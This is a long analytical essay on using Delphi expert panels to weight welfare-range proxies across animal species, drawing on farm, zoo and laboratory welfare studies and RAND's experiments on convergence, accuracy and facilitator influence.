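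This seems a sensible use of experts' time, since they don't have to defend scores that nobody disputes. But it can miss disagreements between the groups. If all seven members of one group gave a condition a score of 1 and all seven of the other gave it a 5, neither group would discuss it, because the standard deviation within each group would be zero. A facilitator could avoid this by calculating the spread across the whole panel before splitting it into groups.

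The original list had a single item for frightening or uncomfortable stimuli caused by humans. At the experts' suggestion, Chen and colleagues split it into stimuli caused by staff and volunteers and stimuli caused by visitors. Both new items had a final median of 3 for prevalence. Chen and colleagues also multiplied severity by duration to calculate each condition's impact on individual dogs. Only the item about staff and volunteers was among the 20 conditions with the greatest impact, a difference the original item would have hidden.

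### How a different threshold would change the list

The thresholds in these studies measured different things. The two primate panels kept an indicator if enough experts said yes, so their thresholds measured agreement. Chen and colleagues kept a condition if its median score for prevalence, severity or duration was at least 3, so their threshold measured how serious the panel thought the condition was. The British cut-off of 3 was similar.

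A condition can pass this second kind of threshold even when the experts disagree widely. For example, lack of natural light made the list of conditions with a high impact on individual dogs with a median score of 9, exactly the minimum required, though the middle half of the experts' scores ranged from 4 to 16. Chen and colleagues call their method score-based to distinguish it from a Delphi that seeks consensus.

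The number of items a panel keeps also depends on how many criteria each item has to meet. The Taiwanese panel kept 49 of its 59 conditions because a high score on any one of three scales was enough. Only 16 had a median of at least 3 for prevalence, so at most 16 could have passed if Chen and colleagues had required high scores on all three.

The capuchin study's published percentages show how much the results depend on the threshold chosen. The table shows the effect of applying four thresholds to the 28 indicators that passed for the audit.

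| Threshold | Yes votes needed from 23 experts | Pass on all three criteria | Pass on validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17 | 28 | 28 |
| 75% | 18 | 18 | 28 |
| 80% | 19 | 10 | 28 |
| 90% | 21 | 5 | 20 |

Raising the threshold from 70 to 75 per cent requires only one more vote but removes ten indicators, including body condition, which 21 of the 23 experts considered valid. Nine of the ten fail on reliability and the other on practicality. An 80 per cent threshold would remove 18 of the 28 indicators, even though at least 19 experts considered each of those 18 valid.

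The researchers chose the 70 per cent threshold in advance because earlier studies had used it, which isn't a reason to think that 70 is better than 75. Publishing the percentages was more useful because readers can apply their own threshold.

Percentage agreement is the usual way to define consensus elsewhere too. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, found that 81 per cent of the 287 studies they reviewed used it. But the percentage means little without the scale. They describe an experiment that applied a 75 per cent threshold to scales of three, five and nine points. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, but the number of points that counted as agreement also differed between scales.

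Measures of spread depend on the scale as well. The capuchin researchers decided against a third round because the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, was no higher than 0.5 for any indicator. If 17 of 23 experts say yes and 6 say no, the coefficient is about 0.59 when yes counts as 1 and no as 0, but about 0.25 when yes counts as 2 and no as 1. The same answers would therefore lead to another round under the first coding but not the second.

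### Valid but hard to measure

For the macaque panel, Truelove and colleagues gave each indicator an overall score by averaging its percentages on the three criteria, which mixed validity with feasibility.

| | Valid | Reliable | Feasible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood in waste | 94.9% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.9% |
| Room temperature | 85.3% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 92.2% |

More experts thought that blood in an animal's waste reflects its welfare, but room temperature has the higher average because anyone with a thermometer can measure it. This makes sense for an inspector who has half a day to assess 500 monkeys. Hair loss, an example from Truelove and colleagues, takes much more work to assess. An assessor has to examine the animals or find their records, then work out whether a monkey lost its hair because of an experiment or because its companion groomed it too much.

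Including feasibility in a proxy's weight would be a mistake. Judgment bias tests take a long time because the animals have to learn what the tones mean. That is a reason to run fewer of them, but once someone has tested pigs, the effort involved doesn't change what we can infer from the result about their welfare range. A panel that gave judgment bias fewer points for being difficult to test would favour easy proxies like neuron counts. Feasibility should instead affect which proxies go on the list and which studies get funded.

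A noisy measurement is weaker evidence, but the simulation in the 2023 proposal already draws credible papers more often than doubtful ones. If the panel also lowered a proxy's weight because studies of it tend to be unreliable, it would count the same fault twice. The question could ask the experts to assume that researchers have measured the trait properly, leaving the quality of each study to the literature review.

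### What carries over to proxy weights

The most useful lesson is probably how many people to invite. Of the people invited, 8 per cent completed both rounds of the macaque study and 28 per cent completed both rounds of the capuchin study. To finish with 20 experts, a facilitator would have to invite about 245 people at the macaque study's rate or about 70 at the capuchin study's. There may not be 245 people who know enough about evidence for welfare across distant species. A panel drawn from a personal network is easier to keep together, as in Taiwan, but Schifano and Niederberger report advice against snowball sampling because it can produce a panel that is too uniform. Here, a network could easily consist of people who already agree on whether bees are sentient.

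Panellists who stay may also differ from those who leave. Truelove and colleagues suspect that the people who completed both rounds were particularly interested in the final list, since nearly half worked in behavioural management or animal welfare. Panellists' professions can affect the weights they give, so a facilitator should compare the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed.

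The first macaque questionnaire contained 345 judgments and was meant to take about 25 minutes, or about four seconds per judgment. That may be enough time to say whether appetite is a feasible indicator, but it is too little to weigh the evidence about nociceptors. A weighting panel would do better to assess ten proxies with written reasons than 90 without the time or space to explain.

Three other practices would transfer easily. Facilitators can let experts add proxies and split ambiguous ones, as the capuchin and dog panels did. They can use meetings or later rounds mainly for proxies on which the whole panel is divided. They can also randomize the order of proxies for each expert, as Chen and colleagues did. Schifano and Niederberger cite evidence that question order affects answers.

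The panels' answers can't serve as weights, because the percentage of experts who call an indicator valid doesn't measure how strong they think the evidence is. If every expert thought that nociceptors were very slight evidence of a large welfare range, nociceptors would still score 100 per cent. The 28 capuchin indicators all scored between 83 and 100 per cent on validity, so using these scores as weights would give the indicators almost equal weight.

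The dog panel's scores are closer to weights because they have magnitudes. But a severity of 4 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much suffering as a severity of 2, so the product of severity and duration is only a rough guide to how bad a condition is. Dividing 100 points among proxies requires experts to state the ratios between the proxies' weights.

Weighting welfare proxies would also be a less familiar task for the experts. Someone who has cared for capuchins for ten years has seen many healthy and unhealthy ones and can say which signs distinguish them. Nobody has learned from similar experience which traits distinguish animals with large welfare ranges from those with small ones. The British study covered several species, but it used a separate group of experts for each and never ranked the problems of pigs against those of hens.

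Researchers can also test an indicator of present welfare after a panel has chosen it. *Welfare Assessment Tools in Zoos* (Jones, Sherwen and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which keepers rated how tense clouded leopards were and how much they paced. Leopards with high ratings had more stress hormone breakdown products in their faeces. A similar study could show a macaque panel that it had chosen a bad indicator, but no hormone rises with the size of an animal's welfare range.

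Jones and colleagues also discuss an attempt to adapt a farm animal assessment to foxes and mink. The lesson was that different species can share some measures, but each species needs its own set of measures and its own weights. Separate weights are reasonable for assessing whether a mink is doing well for a mink. To compare the welfare ranges of mink and salmon with a weighted average, researchers need common weights, because otherwise a difference in scores might only reflect a difference in weights. Experts used to assessing one species at a time may find common weights artificial. They may be right about some proxies, so a facilitator should let them explain which ones depend on the species.

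The question would also be harder to answer. Schifano and Niederberger cite a recommendation to keep items under 25 words and a finding that long or abstract statements lead to more moderate judgments. A question about how many of 100 imaginary species would show judgment bias is long and abstract. If experts respond by staying near the middle of the scale, the proxies will get similar weights and the panel will seem to agree more than it does. A pilot in which a few experts explain aloud how they chose their numbers could reveal this before the first round.

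### Reporting a weighting panel

Published Delphi studies often omit details that readers need to judge the result. According to *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024), reviews have found studies that don't report what feedback the experts received, why the researchers chose that number of rounds, when they defined consensus or how many experts answered in each round. Some researchers have even called a single-round survey a Delphi study.

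Niederberger and colleagues used a Delphi panel to write a reporting guideline, DELPHISTAR. They invited 1,072 people who had published work about the Delphi method or using it. Of these, 91 completed the first round, 69 the second and 56 the third. The panel considered 65 items, and at least 75 per cent of the experts rated 38 of them 6 or 7 out of 7, which was the threshold. Twenty of the 38 concern the method of the study being reported.

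Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) published a parallel guideline for biomedicine, *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*. It mainly covers human health, but *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* explains that it works for any method of reaching consensus. This could help with hybrids like the British study, whose final ranking came from a workshop. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* says it is too early to tell how widely researchers will adopt either guideline.

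For a panel on proxy weights, reporting to this standard would mean publishing at least the following:

- how the facilitator found the experts, how many received an invitation and how many answered each round;
- the full wording of the questions, including whether they asked for importance weights or likelihood ratios;
- the feedback that the experts saw between rounds;
- the consensus threshold and the rule for stopping, with the date on which the facilitator chose them;
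- any departure from the plan, such as accepting 67.5 per cent after aiming for 70.

Running the 2023 proposal's simulation would also require the facilitator to publish each panellist's complete set of weights, because averages and percentages are not enough.

This could conflict with anonymity. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research*, guidance from 2026, recommends naming the experts if they consent, and suggests an attachment that lists their qualifications and can disclose conflicts of interest. On a panel of 15 with only one specialist in bees, anyone who saw the weights beside each expert's discipline would know which were hers. The capuchin researchers withheld individual responses to protect confidentiality. A weighting panel could publish the weights without disciplines and list the experts' qualifications and interests separately, as long as it told the experts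 this before they answered the first question.

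## Surveys of cattle and pig experts: how panel membership changes the weights

Publishing a panel's weights without the experts' disciplines protects their anonymity, but readers can't tell whether the vets and the neuroscientists answered differently. In *Influence of Professional Affiliation on Expert’s View on Welfare Measures*, Otten, Rousing and Forkman (2017) looked for such differences in Denmark by comparing the weights that four professions gave to aspects of cattle and pig welfare.

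The weights came from single surveys, not Delphi rounds, so the results show what membership does to a panel's weights before any feedback.

### Dividing points between thirst, disease and emotional state

The first surveys, in November 2011 and January 2012, went to 32 cattle experts, of whom 20 answered, and 14 pig experts, of whom 12 answered. In 2016, for a national welfare index, the organisers asked a body representing each profession to nominate 10 to 15 people. This time 39 cattle experts and 29 pig experts answered, none of whom had taken part before. The analysis covers slightly fewer people than answered.

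| | Cattle, 2011 | Cattle, 2016 | Pigs, 2012 | Pigs, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practising vets | 7 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Production consultants | 7 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Welfare control officers | 3 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Researchers | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 19 | 35 | 11 | 23 |

Experts divided 120 points among 12 criteria in the first surveys, and 100 points among eight criteria for cattle or ten for pigs in 2016. Otten and colleagues rescaled the answers to compare eight criteria for each species. Converted back to points out of 100, the cattle experts' median weights in 2016 were 20 for thirst, 15 each for hunger, resting comfort and disease, 10 each for injuries and ease of movement, and 5 each for emotional state and the bond with humans.

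The cattle experts' weights for hunger, thirst and emotional state differed by profession to a statistically significant degree. When Otten and colleagues compared the professions in pairs, control officers and consultants differed significantly on hunger (p = 0.04) and nearly did on thirst (p = 0.06). Researchers and control officers gave thirst the most weight, while vets and consultants gave disease the most. Consultants gave emotional state more weight than the other three groups, which Otten and colleagues found surprising. The professions did not differ significantly on the other five criteria.

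Pig experts from different professions did not differ significantly on anything. This is weak evidence that they agreed, because the groups were small and included no vets.

Weights often varied more within a profession than between professions. For example, the researchers' weights for emotional state in cattle had a standard deviation of nearly 7 points, while the median weight among all cattle experts in 2016 was 5.

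Disease fell from first place among the cattle criteria in 2011 to fourth in 2016, but its median weight only fell from about 16 points to 15. The median weight for thirst rose from 15 to 20. Control officers, who cared most about thirst, went from 16 per cent of the panel to 34 per cent. The experts may have changed their minds about thirst, or the organisers may have asked different experts. We can't tell which from the two surveys, and the same problem would arise if two panels with different members weighted welfare proxies.

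The low weight for emotional state would be odd if the experts were hedonists. Welfare Quality, a European project that developed farm welfare assessments, ranked emotional state third among its criteria for dairy cows, behind thirst and disease. Otten and colleagues suggest that the Danish panels gave it less weight because many members had a background in veterinary medicine or animal husbandry, although new Danish welfare laws may also have affected the answers. A facilitator who wants weights that assume hedonism should therefore state that assumption in the question.

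### How much profession explains

An earlier survey shows more clearly how large the differences are. For *How do different kinds of animal experts view and weigh animal welfare*, Nøhr, Lund and colleagues (2016) contacted 307 experts in six European countries, and 196 answered. The experts rated 17 indicators from 0 (a very poor indicator of welfare) to 10 (a very good one). The table gives their mean ratings for cattle.

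| | Health indicators | Standard deviation | Behaviour indicators | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control officers | 6.5 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Researchers | 7.3 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Consultants | 7.9 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Vets | 6.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 1.7 |

Consultants rated the health indicators 1.4 points higher than control officers did, but two control officers picked at random would typically differ by about 2 points. Profession accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in these ratings.

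Education mattered even less. Only 2 of the 24 comparisons between people with different degrees were significant, which is close to what chance would produce. Two people trained as vets may see welfare differently if one treats cows and the other inspects farms.

Some of the difference between professions may come from how people use a scale, since consultants tended to give high ratings and vets low ones. Having each person divide a fixed number of points among the indicators removes this effect. Someone who rates every indicator 8 and someone who rates every indicator 6 would both divide 100 points equally.

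Experts from different professions can disagree widely on particular questions. Bracke, Edwards and colleagues (2008), in *Expert opinion as 'validation' of risk assessment applied to calf welfare*, asked 38 experts to score 11 housing systems for calves from 0 to 10, and 24 answered. For the "baby box", a crate in which a veal calf lives alone, the median score was 0 among the 11 ethologists (scientists who study animal behaviour) and 6 among the 8 vets. The other five experts, who had both backgrounds, also had a median of 0. The overall median of 3 therefore represented neither the ethologists' view nor the vets'.

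The vets and ethologists disagreed even though the questionnaire gave them the same definition of welfare, which was what matters to the animals from their point of view. Bracke and colleagues suggest that the vets may have been thinking of hygiene, which is better when calves live apart. However, the two groups also differed in their connection to a European Food Safety Authority report on calves. All the vets had contributed to the report or advised on it, while the ethologists were included because it cited their work.

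### Removing one expert out of five

In a small panel, each member's answers have more effect on the weights. For *Benchmarking Farm Animal Welfare*, Sandøe, Hansen and colleagues (2020) asked six university experts, each from a different European country, to set the weights for a comparison of national pig welfare standards, and five answered. The experts scored different conditions from 0 to 10 on each of 15 dimensions, such as space for sows and tail docking, and gave each dimension a weight from 1 to 5. Sandøe and colleagues used the mean answers to score five countries on a scale from 0 (the most cost-efficient production) to 100 (the best welfare achievable in commercial farming).

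These judgments sometimes reversed the ranking that people who knew the standards would have expected. The Danish retailer Coop had created its welfare label partly in protest at the government's, which it thought too lenient. But Coop's lowest grade scored below the government's two lowest grades, because the government's label had an explicit requirement about handling tail-biting, which the experts thought was important.

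Denmark's score varied widely when Sandøe and colleagues recalculated it with each expert's answers in turn, but the countries' rankings stayed similar. Every expert's answers put Sweden and the United Kingdom ahead of the Netherlands, and the Netherlands ahead of Germany and Denmark. Three experts' answers put Germany fourth and Denmark fifth, and the other two experts' answers reversed that order.

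| Panel | Germany's average rank | Denmark's average rank |
|---|---|---|
| All five experts | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Without one of the three who favoured Germany | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Without one of the two who favoured Denmark | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| One of the three replaced by someone who favours Denmark | 4.6 | 4.4 |

Losing one expert can produce a tie between Germany and Denmark, and replacing one can reverse their order. The benchmark itself averages scores instead of ranks, so the effect on the published result could be larger or smaller. No single departure would move the Netherlands from third place. Five experts may therefore be enough to detect a big difference, but they are too few to rank countries that are close together, and the difference between Germany and Denmark was not statistically significant.

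When experts weight proxies on a 100-point scale, replacing one member of a panel of five can move the mean weight by up to 20 points, compared with up to 5 points in a panel of 20.

A peer reviewer asked Sandøe and colleagues why they had used so few experts and said the experts' disciplines were surely relevant. In the published paper, Sandøe and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise with many more experts from various disciplines and professions.

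### Who is an expert on welfare ranges?

Cattle vets and pig consultants work with the animals they are judging, but it is less obvious who should judge proxies for welfare range. Comparative psychologists, who study how different species learn and solve problems, can say whether success in a reversal learning test shows flexible learning or something simpler. Neuroscientists know what happens in human brains when people report pain, and which of the brain structures involved are also found in other animals. Welfare scientists know how animals behave when they are faring well or badly. Philosophers can say which theories of consciousness would make a trait relevant, and may notice when an argument assumes its conclusion.

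This is all useful, but it doesn't cover the link between a trait and the intensity of feeling. To use judgment bias as a proxy for welfare range, an expert has to accept that the animals show it, that a mood causes it, and that species with the trait can have more intense moods than species without it. Psychologists can test the first claim and find evidence about the second, but nobody has data on the third.

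Studies of humans don't fill this gap. Researchers can compare brain activity with people's reports of how much something hurts, which can show what differs between mild and severe pain. But almost everyone they study has the same basic traits, so the comparison can't show how much less a human would feel without the capacity for judgment bias.

Bracke and colleagues pointed out that the experts in their calf survey were specialists in particular areas rather than impartial generalists. A proxy panel would have the same limitation, so the facilitator should let members skip questions outside their field, as the non-vets on the Taiwanese dog panel did with most diseases. But the question of how a proxy is linked to intensity would be outside every member's field, so they would all have equally good reason to skip it.

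### When beliefs about fish set the weights

Experts who can't observe this link may choose weights that fit what they already believe about particular animals. Suppose the only two proxies are nociceptors and a cortex, and that pigs have both while salmon have only nociceptors. An expert who is convinced that fish suffer gives nociceptors 80 points out of 100 and a cortex 20, so salmon score 0.8 of the pig's welfare range. An expert who is convinced that fish don't suffer gives nociceptors 10 points and a cortex 90, so salmon score 0.1.

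| Panel of ten | Salmon, mean weights | Salmon, median weights |
|---|---|---|
| 7 convinced, 3 sceptical | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 3 convinced, 7 sceptical | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The facilitator has largely decided the result by choosing whom to invite. Using the median makes the effect of the majority even larger here.

Reasoning backwards can be reasonable. If someone has good grounds for thinking that salmon feel very little, the presence of nociceptors in salmon is a reason to trust nociceptors less as a proxy. But a charity using the weights to find out how much salmon feel would only learn what the panel already thought.

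An expert's doubts about sentience could also be counted twice. If a panellist lowers the weight of nociceptors because she doubts that fish are sentient, multiplying the result by the probability of sentience, as Rethink Priorities did, would lower the salmon estimate again for the same reason. The facilitator could avoid this by first asking each expert for a probability of sentience, then asking for weights that assume all the animals are sentient.

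The people who agree to take part may not be typical either. Someone who thinks the idea of insect suffering is silly has little reason to spend 13 hours weighting proxies for it. Researchers who study insect sentience would be obvious candidates for the panel, but many of them presumably chose the subject because they thought insects might be sentient.

### A broad panel or a narrow one

The best argument for a broad panel is that no discipline has shown it can judge the link to intensity, so none should set the weights alone. Each field also has habits that its members may not notice. In the calf survey, vets rated castration and dehorning without anaesthetic as less important than other experts did. Bracke and colleagues suggest that this may be because such procedures are routine in veterinary work. Comparative psychologists might similarly overrate the cognitive tests they design, and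 a panel made up only of them would have nobody from another field to point this out.

Supporters of a narrow panel can reply that adding people who don't know the evidence won't improve the answer. A philosopher who has never read a study of transitive inference can only guess how informative it is, and her guess counts as much as an experimenter's answer. A few specialists can also read the same studies and examine each other's reasons in detail, which is harder for 50 people who share little vocabulary.

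A panel of specialists should also need fewer members, because specialists can be expected to disagree less. Otten and colleagues cite earlier welfare studies that used 5 to 13 highly specialised experts, compared with 22 to 56 for mixed panels. Their own results give little support to this expectation, since researchers and vets varied a lot in how they weighted the cattle criteria.

Specialists may also have an interest in the result. Welfare Quality consulted its own project partners, assuming they knew the measures best. Otten and colleagues note that these experts may have been biased when judging their own contributions.

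A broad panel seems better suited to judging the link to intensity, and specialists seem better suited to judging the steps before it. A facilitator could have small groups of specialists summarize what each proxy shows, then give the summaries to a broader panel that sets the weights. The broader panel should still be people who have worked on animal minds or welfare in some way, because members of the public are even less likely to have a reason for giving nociceptors 30 points instead of 60.

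### Remedies for a one-sided panel

Publishing the selection rules is the easiest remedy. New Zealand's National Animal Welfare Advisory Committee (NAWAC) used a modified Delphi process to assess housing systems for pigs, and disclosed that the panel consisted of its own pigs sub-committee and a representative of the industry body NZ Pork. Readers can take this into account, but they can't tell how a different panel would have answered. A selection rule can also look neutral and still favour one side. For example, inviting everyone who has published five papers on fish sentience might exclude most of the people who think the subject deserves little research.

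Quotas by discipline would prevent the worst imbalances if the facilitator could fill them. In 2016, the Danish organisers wanted at least ten people from each profession, but got five consultants and six researchers for cattle, and no vets for pigs.

Facilitators can correct for unequal numbers afterwards by giving each discipline the same total weight. Bracke, Koene and colleagues (2019), in *Broiler welfare trade-off*, received answers from 20 welfare scientists and 7 vets about housing for meat chickens. Weighting the two groups equally would make each vet's answer count nearly three times as much as each scientist's. This makes sense if the vets know something the scientists don't, but it also magnifies any quirks in the seven vets' answers.

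If proxy experts are like the cattle experts, whose professions explained little of the variance, quotas for every discipline would not control for most of the disagreement. A panel that met every quota could still consist mostly of people who are convinced that fish suffer.

Quotas by view address this directly. The facilitator could ask potential members how likely they think it is that salmon and bees are sentient, then choose people with a range of answers. It is hard to decide how many to choose from each side. Equal numbers would give a view held by one researcher in 20 half the votes, while matching the proportions in the field would preserve whatever made the field one-sided. People might also misstate their views to get a place, or feel that they had been invited to defend them. A modest rule, such as requiring at least three members on each side, would ensure that the panel hears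 both sets of arguments, though it would not necessarily make the average fair.

Larger panels reduce the effect of chance but not of bias. The cattle experts' weights for thirst in 2016 had a standard deviation of about 6 points. For panels drawn at random from experts like these, the standard error of the mean weight would be about 2.6 points with 5 members and 1 point with 35. But if the invitations went mostly to people who overrate thirst by 10 points, the mean would be too high by nearly that much however many of them answered. A large panel could then be more misleading than a small one, because its narrow margin of error would make the weight look more reliable.

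Reporting results by subgroup is the most useful of these remedies because the facilitator doesn't need to know the right mixture of members. *The Effect of Steps to Promote Higher Levels of Farm Animal Welfare* (Averós, Aparicio and colleagues, 2013) reports how five groups rated welfare indicators from 1 to 5. Researchers and advisers rated behaviour at 4.5 and health at 4.3, while the farming community rated behaviour at 4.1 and health at 4.4. These differences are small, and those for health were not significant, but readers can see them. Consensus reached by discussion, the main method in the European Food Safety Authority's later opinion *Welfare of calves*, doesn't reveal such differences if only the agreed answer is reported.

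A proxy panel should report its weights by discipline and by members' prior views on sentience. To protect anonymity, the facilitator could merge any group with fewer than about five members. Results from small groups would still be uncertain, and subgroup figures can't show which group is right. But in the salmon example, a charity would learn that the estimate is 0.8 with one group's weights and 0.1 with the other's, and that the choice between them depends mostly on whether one already believes fish suffer.

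## Experiments on convergence and accuracy in Delphi panels

The surveys of cattle and pig experts recorded each person's weights once. In a Delphi panel, the experts' weights would probably move closer together after they saw the feedback. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that the spread of answers narrowed with each round in most of RAND's experiments. Showing that the answers also become more accurate is much harder.

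The atomic bomb experiment by Dalkey and Helmer could show whether the experts came to agree, but not whether their answers were accurate. To test accuracy, RAND needed questions with known answers.

### Questions with answers in an almanac

In 1968, Dalkey and his team paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess. They worked in groups of 11 to 30, and most groups answered 20 questions. Between rounds, the experimenters usually showed them only the median and quartiles of the group's answers.

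Dalkey compared the medians from the first two rounds on 220 questions. The second median was more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and unchanged on 80. In each of the 11 groups, the median improved on at least as many questions as it worsened on, and results this favourable would rarely occur by chance alone. But the improvements were small, and the second median was no more accurate than the first on 131 questions.

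The students might have improved just by thinking again. To test this, Dalkey had two groups answer the same 20 questions twice without seeing a summary, then a third time after seeing one.

| | Second answer, no summary | Third answer, after a summary |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 9 better, 9 worse | 6 better, 6 worse |
| Another group | 4 better, 7 worse | 9 better, 5 worse |

Dalkey concluded that answering again without feedback doesn't help, and the table supports this. He also says that both groups definitely improved once they had feedback, but only one of them improved between the second and third answers.

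He describes a study by Campbell that was more favourable to Delphi. Graduate students forecast 16 economic indices, some through a Delphi and others by any method they liked. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices and the others on 2. When two of the Delphi groups then met to discuss some of the indices, their answers got worse in seven of nine cases. Nine cases are very few, but they give some reason to doubt that a workshop after the questionnaires, like the one that rewrote the British ranking of farm animal problems, makes the result more accurate.

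### Why revising can bring a group closer to the truth

In his explanation, Dalkey distinguishes holdouts, who keep their first answer, from swingers, who change it. If the holdouts are more accurate and the swingers move towards the group's average, the average moves towards the holdouts' answers and usually improves. This can happen even if nobody learns anything new about the subject of the question.

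Suppose five people answer a question, and two of them revise after seeing the average.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Three holdouts | 45, 50, 55 | 45, 50, 55 |
| Two swingers | 80, 90 | 65, 70 |
| Mean | 64 | 57 |
| Median | 55 | 55 |
| Error of the mean if the truth is 50 | 14 | 7 |
| Error of the mean if the truth is 85 | 21 | 28 |

The revision halves the error of the mean if the truth is 50, because the panelists who kept their estimates were nearly right. If the truth is 85, it makes the mean worse, because the panelists who changed their estimates had been nearly right at first.

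The median stays at 55 in both cases, because a median moves only if somebody's estimate crosses it. So estimates drifting towards the middle cannot explain why Dalkey's medians improved.

His data support the first part of the explanation, since the holdouts were more accurate than the whole group in the first round. However, the number of questions on which the whole group beat the holdouts rose from 94 in the first round to 125 in the second. If the swingers had only moved towards the average, the group could not have overtaken holdouts who started out more accurate.

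Dalkey therefore proposed that a person's answer is subject to two forces, which he called the pull of the median and the pull of the true answer. The pull of the median was much stronger, but among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth tended to move more. He couldn't explain how they did this, though people who are mostly guessing may have less reason to defend their answers.

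The holdouts also tended to have answers near the median, so many of them had little reason to move. Their accuracy may mainly show that the median was roughly right. If the median is wrong, an expert with the correct answer is far from it and feels the most pressure to change their answer. Self-confidence might not help identify who is right, because the students who rated their own competence highest were no more accurate than the whole group.

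Personality also affects who changes their answers. Mulgrave and Ducanis, in a chapter of *The Delphi Method* (edited by Linstone and Turoff), describe a Delphi with 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, who had taken a test of dogmatism. They expected the most dogmatic students to change their answers least, but those students changed them more. The table shows how many of the students whose answers fell outside the interquartile range changed them in the second round.

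| | Most dogmatic | Least dogmatic |
|---|---|---|
| Almanac questions | 76% | 63% |
| Questions about schools | 65% | 54% |
| What American values will be in 1980 | 75% | 51% |
| What American values should be | 72% | 59% |

Mulgrave and Ducanis suggest that dogmatic people look for an authority and that the median served as one. They didn't report whether the changes made the answers more accurate, so the dogmatic students may have been right to change theirs. But the results are a reason not to assume that people change their answers only because they know less.

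The last row is the most worrying for a panel on proxy weights. Students were asked what a country's values should be, which can't be looked up, yet most of those with unusual answers changed them after seeing what the others thought.

### False feedback about a weight

In *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, another chapter of the same collection, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer measured the group's influence by giving participants false reports of the group's answers. The 21 participants, from a class in transportation planning, used a nine-point scale to rate the importance of nine goals for an imaginary transport link. Like proxy weights, these ratings cannot be checked against known correct values.

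After the first round, the experimenters returned accurate histograms for eight of the goals. For the ninth, keeping construction and operating costs low, they altered the histogram so that the group seemed to care less about costs than it did. The true mean was 6.14.

In the second round, some participants moved towards the false mean. The histogram changed by 38 per cent, so at least 8 of the 21 people changed their rating. The average change for the other eight goals was 17 per cent. The participants then saw their real second-round answers. Scheibe and colleagues report that the third-round histogram again looked similar to the first, though slightly lower.

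Their own figures suggest that the recovery was less complete. The net change between the second and third rounds was only 14 per cent, or three people. If the 38 per cent is the change from the true first-round histogram, the third-round histogram must still have differed from it by at least five people.

By the fourth round, the mean rating for costs had fallen by 0.28 from its starting value, to 5.86. It was the only one of the nine means to fall, while the others rose by 0.31 on average. This looks like a lasting effect, but one goal that nobody had tampered with moved by 0.90, so the fall could have had other causes. A second group that saw the true histogram would have made the result much easier to interpret.

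The participants who conformed most were less happy with the process. They reported that it was harder to learn from the feedback and to express their own ideas. Scheibe and colleagues suspect that some of them changed their answers but kept their original opinions. Anonymity may make this easier, since nobody will ask them to defend the new answer.

The experiment also shows how much power a facilitator has. A panellist knows only her own answer, so she can't tell whether the summary is accurate. A facilitator can influence the panel even without lying. In the earlier hypothetical panel of five experts, the facilitator could report either the median of 25 or the mean of 31, which would give the experts different figures to move towards. Feedback can also guide the panel unintentionally, which Hsu and Sandford (2007), in *The Delphi Technique*, list among the things to consider when designing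 a study.

Publishing every first-round answer at the end would let panellists check that theirs was included and let anyone recalculate the summaries. This might deter a dishonest facilitator, but it would reveal a mistake only after the panel had responded to it.

Critics of Delphi thought that such influence was part of the ordinary method. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a review published by RAND itself, called conventional Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique". Sackman would have kept it only as an informal exercise and otherwise replaced it with more rigorous questionnaires. His book, *Delphi Critique*, describes the outcome as "manipulated group suggestion" rather than real consensus. It also cites evidence that expert and lay opinions are usually indistinguishable.

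Dalkey's experiments answer part of this criticism, because his medians improved slightly more often than they got worse on questions whose answers he could check. But his subjects were students, so the results can't show that the method makes good use of expertise. A facilitator could test this by giving the questionnaire on proxies to people who have never studied animals. If they chose much the same weights as the experts, it would be hard to claim that the experts' knowledge had shaped the result.

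### Weights that nobody can look up

Dalkey discussed a task very similar to weighting proxies, in which a panel divides 100 points among an organisation's objectives. He called this a value judgment and accepted that there may be no sense in which such weights are accurate. He thought one could still test whether the panel was estimating anything at all. If it was, he expected three things:

- the answers should form a reasonable distribution, neither flat nor split between two extremes;
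- they should converge when the panel sees feedback;
- two similar panels should reach similar answers and revise them in the same direction.

Proxy weights depend on how good each trait is as evidence, so they aren't purely value judgments, but these tests still apply to them.

If half the experts on a panel about fish gave nociceptors 80 points and the rest gave them 10, the panel might fail the test of distribution. The split might mean that the question has no answer, or only that the experts hold two different theories.

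Panels seem to converge too easily. In the transport experiment, the standard deviation of the ratings fell between the first and fourth rounds for all nine goals, including the one with the false histogram, by about a quarter on average. People evidently converge even when the question has no correct answer to discover. Dalkey notes some evidence that purely personal value judgments converge very little, so a failure to converge may be more informative than convergence.

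The most useful test is to compare two panels. Suppose a facilitator randomly splits 20 experts into two panels and shows each panel only its own members' answers.

| Points for judgment bias | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Median, first round | 35 | 55 |
| Median, last round | 35 | 55 |
| Lowest and highest, last round | 30 and 40 | 50 and 60 |

Each half of the panel settled on its own starting point, though either half alone would look as if it had found a precise answer. If the experts were learning from arguments that any well-informed person would accept, the two medians should have moved towards each other.

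Halves of ten people will often differ at first by chance, and Dalkey found that small groups agree with each other less than large ones. The facilitator should therefore check whether the gap shrinks as well as how large it is. A shrinking gap would be good evidence that the experts were responding to something other than their own half's median, but it wouldn't show that the weights were right, because both halves might share a bias. Dividing the panel also means that an argument known to only one expert reaches only half of the others, though the facilitator could bring the halves together for a last round after comparing them.

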